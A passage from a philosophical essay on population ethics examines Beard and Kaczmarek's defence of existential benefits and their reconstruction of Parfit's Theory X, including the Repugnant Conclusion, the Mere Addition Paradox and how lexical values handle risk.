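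Their replies to Frick are stronger. If people ignored the descendants of road accident survivors because good lives are neutral, they would still count the descendants with bad lives, but they don't. Beard and Kaczmarek think a better explanation is that we have no idea how those lives will go. We do count future lives when a policy, such as genetic screening, is meant to improve them. They also object that if only bad lives count, a good population can become worse by growing. Suppose one life in a thousand is miserable and the other 999 are good. Adding another thousand such people would then be bad, because only the miserable life would count.

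### Whether "good for" is only a form of words

Beard told Hear This Idea that Parfit's solution is brilliant and that "the vast majority of people think it makes no sense whatsoever". According to the podcast's write-up, many people take it for "linguistic trickery". Beard's own summary there, that it is "more good for me to exist than not to exist", is open to this charge because it seems to compare how well someone does when they exist with how well they do when they don't. Parfit's principle avoids that comparison by first judging how good each outcome is for the people who exist in it, and then comparing the outcomes.

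It also reverses the verdict in the case of Jack, Jane and Sally, so it is more than a change of words. A later article by Kaczmarek and Beard, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, gives two reasons for accepting existential benefits. The first is that most people already say that creating a miserable life is wrong because it is bad for the person who lives it, so it would be arbitrary to deny that a happy life can be good for someone. The second is that we are grateful to people such as Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a false alarm and so helped avert a nuclear war, even though he did not make those of us who would otherwise never have been born better off than we would have been.

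I think the comparison with miserable lives is the better of these arguments. Someone who rejects it, and counts existential harms but not existential benefits, will find reasons against almost any human future and no corresponding reasons for it, since some lives in it will be bad. This leads towards antinatalism, which Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes as the view that extinction would be better than survival. Roberts discusses antinatalism in response to McMahan's attempt to explain why most people think the opposite.

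But neither argument shows that we owe anyone an existential benefit. We are often most grateful for things we had no right to, such as an unexpected gift. Petrov may have done something very good for people born later without owing it to them.

### Who could complain

A miserable person can object to having been created, but no one can have a grievance about not having been born. If humanity survives, future people receive the benefit of existing and have nothing to complain about, and if it dies out, they never exist to complain.

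Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the relevant reasons belong to people in the outcome where they exist and are glad to exist. Parfit's case of Clare gives this some support. Clare can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Parfit thinks it would be wrong not to wait, because of how much the second child would have benefited. So facts about a merely possible person can make an act wrong. But Parfit's explanation is that Clare would make things go worse, not that she would wrong the child she never has. A contractualist who thinks an act is wrong only if someone could complain of it can accept that waiting has the better outcome and still deny that people who never exist can be wronged.

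In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard offer another argument, which does identify people who would have a complaint. They claim that causing extinction would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. In their example, a man gives a stranger part of his liver, shortening his own life by ten years. The stranger then drinks heavily and dies four months after the operation. The stranger seems to have wronged the donor by wasting the gift.

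Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that this argument also depends on an unsupported assumption about existential benefits. She compares us to neighbours who receive a million dollars from someone who hopes they will spend it on their children's education, but who buy a new kitchen instead. She doesn't think they have betrayed anyone's trust, because they never agreed to anything. Kaczmarek and Beard think they have, though perhaps with good enough reason. They also reply that their argument about the past needs only the claim that a good life can be good for the person living it, and not the "far more controversial" claim that existential benefits give rise to duties. Their 2019 paper does need the second claim, so the argument about the past is easier to defend.

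### A duty to have children

If failing to create a happy person can wrong them, couples who decide against having children might seem to wrong the children they could have had. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that existential claims can have less weight than the claims of people who exist anyway. They also think many people's views about procreation partly reflect prospective parents' interest in deciding for themselves.

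This answers the objection about couples, but it makes the case against extinction harder to defend. Scanlon's theory compares the complaints of individuals rather than simply adding them up. A possible child of a reluctant couple has the same kind of claim as a person who would have been born in the year 3000. If that claim is too weak to require the couple to have a child, it is not obvious how it could be strong enough to make extinction wrong.

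I think the best reply is that pregnancy and two decades of raising a child are a great burden to impose on someone who doesn't want them, while a ban on starting a war that would kill everyone burdens almost nobody. Even a weak claim could count against the war. It would count for much less in Parfit's case of the thousand-year lives, where survival would require people to have children and to give up centuries of life. So Beard and Kaczmarek's argument works better against a catastrophe than against a voluntary end to humanity. But it would matter most in the voluntary case, because a war that kills everyone already wrongs its victims.

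The difference in burdens also helps answer Finneron-Burns's worry that every action would be wrong. Almost any policy prevents some people from existing, but other people usually exist instead, and their claims are about as strong. With extinction, the only people with claims on the other side are those who would gain from causing it.

### What follows if the argument works

If contractualists can accept existential claims, someone who rejects the total view and holds that only effects on people matter can still count the loss of future lives against extinction. That would answer part of Beard and Torres's criticism of the field, since researchers could give weight to future people without adopting the impersonal values that most philosophers reject.

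Even if the loss of future people makes extinction wrong, that would not be enough to establish Parfit's ranking of the two wars. The war that kills everyone would be wrong in a way that the war that kills 99% may not be, because it would also prevent the survivors' descendants from existing. But Parfit thought the difference between these two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Deriving that from the number of future people requires adding their benefits together. The Wide Principle allows this when we compare outcomes, but a contractualist who considers complaints one at a time can't reach Parfit's conclusion by counting how many people would have been born.

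## Beard and Kaczmarek's reconstruction of Theory X

Parfit thought Theory X must deal with four problems, and existential benefits helped him with only one of them. The theory had to solve the Non-Identity Problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, avoid what he called the Absurd Conclusion, and solve the Mere Addition Paradox, an argument that reaches the Repugnant Conclusion by adding people with good lives and then levelling everyone's wellbeing. Parfit never said he had found such a theory, but Beard and Kaczmarek argued in 2022 that he had left behind all its parts.

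Beard and Kaczmarek take three principles from Parfit's last two papers on the subject and use a long unpublished draft, "Towards Theory X", to interpret them. They found no version of his planned fourth volume of *On What Matters* among the papers held by McMahan and another philosopher, Larry Temkin. So they are inferring that Parfit was heading towards a single theory made up of all three principles, though the principles themselves are his.

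### The three principles

The Absurd Conclusion, the least familiar of the four problems, arises from one way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, which is to say that within any one period each additional good life adds less value than the one before, up to some ceiling. Parfit thought nobody could say the same about lives full of suffering, because another such life is always as bad as the last. Suppose one person in ten billion has a life not worth living and everyone else has an excellent one. If an enormous number of these people all live in a single century, the value of the good lives reaches the ceiling while the bad lives go on adding up, and the century is very bad overall. If exactly the same lives are spread over ten billion centuries, the value of the good lives stays well below the ceiling in each century and the result is very good.

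Beard and Kaczmarek point out that applying one ceiling to the whole of space and time doesn't help, because a world of mostly good lives could then become very bad just by growing, even if the proportions of good and bad lives stayed the same. For example, it might be good that there is life on Earth, but bad if there were life just like it on many other planets.

Parfit's answer was the Simple View, which holds that anyone's existence is good in itself if their life is worth living, and that this goodness neither diminishes nor reaches a limit as more such people exist. Without a limit, the Absurd Conclusion doesn't arise. But the Repugnant Conclusion becomes harder to avoid, because the value of enough drab lives seems bound to exceed that of any fixed number of excellent ones.

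The Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle builds on the idea that existence can benefit people. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. If the choice is between *n* people at level 100 and 2*n* at level 50, the total benefit is the same, but the first outcome is better because each person benefits more. If the choice is between *n* people at 100 and 2*n* at 75, the first outcome still benefits each person more, but the second has the larger total (150*n* rather than 100*n*), so the principle does not determine which is better overall.

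Parfit thought some conflicts were easier to resolve. In his posthumous paper he compares a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. The second group has a hundred times the total wellbeing, but each person in it has a thousandth as much, and he found it plausible that the first outcome is better. But the principle doesn't rule out that the second outcome would be better if its population were larger still, and he conceded that it doesn't show how to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He also considered only outcomes in which everybody is equally well off. When people are unequally well off, "each" is most naturally read as an average, and adding people in slightly milder agony to a world of agony would raise that average and so be an improvement in one way.

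The remaining principle, the Imprecise Lexical View, comes from Parfit's *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). It holds that many people having a high quality of life is better than any number of lives that are worth living but, in certain ways, much less good. By quality of life Parfit meant something broader than a person's wellbeing. Z troubled him partly because the Best Things in Life would disappear, his phrase for the best creative activity, aesthetic experience, relationships and other things that most make life worth living. In 1986 he had considered a view he called Perfectionism, which holds that losing any of these things is a change for the worse, however much people gain in other ways. He also called this view "crazy", and in correspondence that Beard quotes he said that finding it somewhat plausible was not the same as accepting it.

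This may seem to contradict the Simple View, because if every drab life adds undiminished value, enough of them should exceed any fixed amount. Parfit agreed that this would follow if values were numbers or positions on a scale, but he denied that they are. In the unpublished draft, he compares the case to a judge whose best friend has entered a competition. The judge has a reason to want the friend to win but must ignore it, however strong it is. The comparison is imperfect, because the judge gives friendship no weight, whereas drab lives are supposed to keep making the world better.

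A comparison is imprecise when it has no exact answer even for someone who knows all the facts. Parfit's example is a choice of career. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being the less successful writer is clearly worse than being the more successful one. Parfit calls the medical career and either writing career "imprecisely equally good", and Beard and Kaczmarek also call them roughly comparable. Unlike exact equality, this relation isn't transitive.

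### Blocking the Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit tested the theory on a version of the paradox that he found especially hard to answer:

| World | Who exists |
|---|---|
| A | N people at level 100 |
| Raised A Plus | N people at level 101, and a million times as many at level 95 |
| B | As many people as in Raised A Plus, all at level 99 |

He accepted that Raised A Plus is better than A, since N people are better off than anyone in A and everyone else is nearly as well off. Moving to B takes two points from each of the best-off people and gives everyone else four. The total gain is two million times the total loss, and the inequality disappears. If B is better than Raised A Plus, it is also better than A. The same reasoning leads to a larger world at level 98, and eventually to Z.

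Theory X blocks the move from Raised A Plus to B. B has more wellbeing and more equality, but the best things in its best lives are slightly worse, and Parfit concluded that this conflict of values makes the two worlds imprecisely equally good. If B isn't better than Raised A Plus, the argument no longer shows that B is better than A. And because rough comparability isn't transitive, every world in a long series can be roughly comparable to its neighbours even though the last is much worse than the first. At one point Beard and Kaczmarek write that B is "imprecisely better", but this must be a slip, because a world that is imprecisely better is still better, and the argument would then succeed.

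Parfit admitted that his claim about B was not plausible in itself. He defended it by saying that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, replies that this would show only that Parfit's claim is easier to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, and that another way of avoiding that conclusion might be easier still to accept.

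Parfit had been working on the problem since at least July 2014, when he prepared notes called *How we can avoid the repugnant conclusion* for a conference on effective altruism. He then thought comparisons became imprecise because the populations differed in size. Arrhenius criticised this idea in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision* (2016), and in their exchanges he urged Parfit to appeal to conflicts between values instead. Their papers were due to appear in the same journal issue, but at the last minute Parfit switched to the account Arrhenius had recommended, so Arrhenius's paper criticised a view that Parfit's no longer contained. The change matters because Raised A Plus and B have the same number of people, so a difference in size could not make them hard to compare. Beard and Kaczmarek report anecdotal evidence that Parfit still believed the earlier account and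 hoped to defend it.

Even with the new account, Arrhenius doubts that this case involves a real conflict. Moving to B makes the best things in life slightly worse for N people, but it may also make them better for the million times as many who rise from 95 to 99. If so, the loss and the gain are in the same kind of value, and B has much more of it.

He strengthens the point with a condition called Non-Elitism. Roughly, under this condition, gains for enough of the worst-off people can make up for a slight loss to one of the best-off, if each gain is at least as large as the loss and they all end up equally well off. For example, one person in Raised A Plus might fall from 101 to 99 while a million others rise from 95 to 99. Repeating this N times turns Raised A Plus into B. Anyone who denies that B is better must therefore deny that some exchange of this kind is an improvement, and if a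 million beneficiaries are too few, it is hard to believe that no larger number would be enough. This is a more serious problem than the slightness of the loss, which Parfit had already admitted.

Non-Elitism is also a premise in one of the theorems that seem to rule out Theory X. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) explains that all such theorems combine a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with other attractive conditions and show that no theory can satisfy them all. Theory X can avoid contradiction by rejecting one of these conditions. It meets Parfit's four requirements but doesn't keep everything most people believe about populations.

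Critics disagree about whether Parfit needed imprecision. He also used it against a simpler argument, which says that a larger population can always make up for a small loss of quality. Broome considers this argument an example of a "continuum fallacy". If the premise covers only *some* small loss at each stage, the losses could keep shrinking, so that quality falls from 100 to 99 to 98.5 to 98.25 and so on without ever reaching 98. But Arrhenius states the premise for every slight loss and assumes that a finite number of slight losses connects any two levels, so his version reaches the lowest level. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that Parfit's view is open to objection even if it keeps "better than" transitive.

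### Lives with great goods and great suffering

The Imprecise Lexical View works best if lives in Z are drab throughout. Parfit also described a "Roller-Coaster Z", in which people enjoy everything that people in A enjoy, but also suffer so much that their lives are barely worth living. He said this version raised questions he would not discuss.

Arrhenius thinks it can't be left aside. He imagines a life with sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. A vast population with such lives has lost none of the Best Things in Life, so the theory has no obvious reason to deny that it is better than A. An equally large population of drab lives, in which everyone is slightly better off than the people in the first, seems undeniably better still. But then it would also be better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

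Beard had made a similar argument in 2019, using the biblical figure of Job. Job had love, family and achievement before his misfortunes, and enough suffering afterwards could have made his life barely worth living. A large enough population of people like Job would contain more of the best things than a smaller population of very fortunate people. Beard concluded that Perfectionism alone neither avoids the Repugnant Conclusion nor fully explains why it is repugnant.

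Beard's solution gives suffering and frustration a special badness, beyond how much they reduce a person's wellbeing. Enough suffering can then outweigh any amount of the best things, and enough of the best things can outweigh any amount of suffering. Lives that are barely worth living either lack the best things or contain enough bad things to outweigh them. In both cases, Z is no better than A.

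One drawback of this is that a world where everyone is at level 95 and nobody suffers can be better than an equally large one where everyone is at level 100 but suffers a little. Another is that a life can be good for the person living it and still make the world worse, which contradicts the Simple View. Beard and Kaczmarek cite Beard's argument in a footnote, but they keep the Simple View in Theory X. If the theory needs Beard's solution to deal with lives like Job's, it can't keep all three of Parfit's principles unchanged.

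Another, more direct moral objection is that if nothing makes up for losing the Best Things in Life, preserving great art might matter more than preventing any amount of misery. Parfit rejected that ranking in 1986. He later denied that caring greatly about the quality of life makes someone an elitist who cares most about the best-off people.

In the unpublished draft, Parfit discussed the achievements of the ancient Greeks, which partly depended on slavery. He wrote that we may believe the Greeks ought to have abolished slavery even if this meant losing most of those achievements, but that history would then have been only imprecisely equally good, not better. Many readers will think this gives slavery far too little weight, but Beard and Kaczmarek interpret it more favourably. They argue that if no gain in wellbeing can make up for losing the Best Things in Life, yet abolition would have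 left history no worse, then the evil of slavery must consist in more than lost wellbeing. They infer that Theory X may include a special concern for suffering. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the passage with Parfit's other views, but he never stated the principle, and they say it needs further work.

### Extinction and a broken world

The theory at first gives the same answer Parfit gave in 1984, when he compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The Simple View counts every future life worth living, and the Wide Dual Principle counts the benefits to the people who would live them. If the survivors of the first war would recover and their descendants would flourish, killing the last 1% destroys much more than killing the first 99%.

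Beard and Kaczmarek then change what happens after the 99% war. The survivors live in small tribes through centuries of winter and inherit what the philosopher Tim Mulgan calls a "broken world". Humanity lasts for millions of years, but nobody's life is ever again more than barely worth living. Extinction would still be worse, because those lives have some value, but no number of them can make up for losing the Best Things in Life, which disappeared in the war. The difference between peace and the war is now greater than the difference between the war and extinction, which reverses Parfit's ranking.

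They call such a loss a P-catastrophe, where P stands for perfectionist value, and the risk of one a P-risk. A permanent P-catastrophe would count as an existential catastrophe even without Theory X, but Theory X gives a reason to think that this loss could be most of what makes extinction bad. Even a vast and comfortable population would fit the definition if it had no art, science or deep friendship.

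Parfit never drew this conclusion. In 1984 he didn't say whether he cared more about Sidgwick's ideal goods than about the sum of happiness, but Beard and Kaczmarek think his later papers suggest that he did. He also expected a much better future than the one they imagine. In the last volume of *On What Matters* he wrote that people would increasingly have the power to make life good, and might achieve great goods that we can't yet imagine.

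Parfit's 2016 paper gives a reason to doubt that hardship alone would cause a P-catastrophe. He noted that some political prisoners had lived fairly good lives in solitary confinement, and that people who had lost almost everything could still compose long poems or think about intellectual problems. He could imagine lives that were drab throughout only by supposing that they belonged to beings with much simpler minds than ours. Survivors in tight-knit tribes would presumably still love one another and bring up children well, which he counted among the best things. The reversal of his ranking holds if those things disappear, but a ruined climate and economy might not remove them.

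The theory has a less attractive implication for a humanity that survives. Beard and Kaczmarek adapt a case from *Reasons and Persons* in which people live very well on the Earth's surface for two thousand years, until it becomes uninhabitable and their descendants move into caves, where life is barely worth living. By making a slight sacrifice, the people on the surface could stock the caves so that the next two thousand years would be as good as their own. Repeating this reasoning, with larger sacrifices and longer-lasting supplies, leads to a future in which everybody's life is barely worth living. To avoid this conclusion, Beard and Kaczmarek deny that even the first sacrifice makes history better.

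That is hard to accept, because the sacrifice would double how long people enjoy a very high quality of life. The choice also resembles Parfit's case of Depletion, where a community gains slightly at the expense of later generations. If a slight loss at the top makes two futures only roughly comparable, conserving resources might not be better than depleting them. The theory would then have difficulty solving the Non-Identity Problem, as it was supposed to do.

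### Acting without knowing the outcome

People deciding how to prevent a nuclear war don't know whether the survivors would recover. Parfit usually assumed such uncertainty away. In one case from 1984, a community considers burying nuclear waste where there is no risk of an earthquake for several centuries, but there is a risk after that. He didn't discuss how to weigh this risk, and in similar cases he preferred to assume either that the bad outcome happens or that it doesn't. He later explained that other people had discussed risk well and that he wanted to deal with more fundamental questions about reasons. One associate said the reason was simply that Parfit was too bad at mathematics. Beard and Kaczmarek call the omission unfortunate.

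It is especially awkward for a theory that ranks some goods above any amount of others. Almost any decision might slightly change the chance of preserving the Best Things in Life. If even the smallest chance takes priority, ordinary wellbeing hardly ever affects what we should do. If chances below some threshold don't count, many risks that each seem acceptable can add up to an unacceptable one. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that such theories risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

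Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach defend such theories in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), using standard expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this approach with a case where the total value of wellbeing can never exceed 10, while one of the Best Things in Life is worth 20. No amount of wellbeing could then make up for losing it for certain. But a 25% risk of losing it lowers expected value by only 5, so a large enough gain in wellbeing could justify the risk.

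Taking several such risks can be unacceptable even when each is acceptable alone. With two independent risks of 25%, the chance of losing the good is about 44% and the expected loss is 8.75, which wellbeing can still outweigh. With three, the chance is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, and the expected loss is about 11.6, which wellbeing can't outweigh. Beard and Kaczmarek give a figure above 13 for this loss, but the conclusion is the same.

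Theory X can't use this method anyway, because the Simple View rules out an upper limit on the value of good lives. Beard and Kaczmarek propose limiting comparability instead. When the chance of preserving a superior good is very low, and that good isn't very different in kind from the lesser one, some amount of the lesser good is better. As the chance or the difference in kind increases, even a huge amount of the lesser good becomes at most roughly comparable, and eventually any amount is worse. Between these stages, it is indeterminate which description applies.

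One person's small gamble might then be roughly comparable to playing safe, even though many such gambles together lead to something clearly worse. These claims are consistent for the same reason that a chain of worlds, each roughly comparable to the one before, can end in a world much worse than the first. It is less clear that this gives people enough reason to refuse a gamble, since each of them can truthfully say that refusing would not have been better.

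Beard and Kaczmarek reply with Parfit's remark that we might have a duty to limit global warming if its bad effects would predictably be greater than its good ones, even if the possible futures are too different to rank precisely. That answers the objection that imprecision makes every choice permissible. But the proposal doesn't define where the zones begin or end, so a government could not use it to decide whether to accept a large gain in welfare at a 1% risk to the Best Things in Life.
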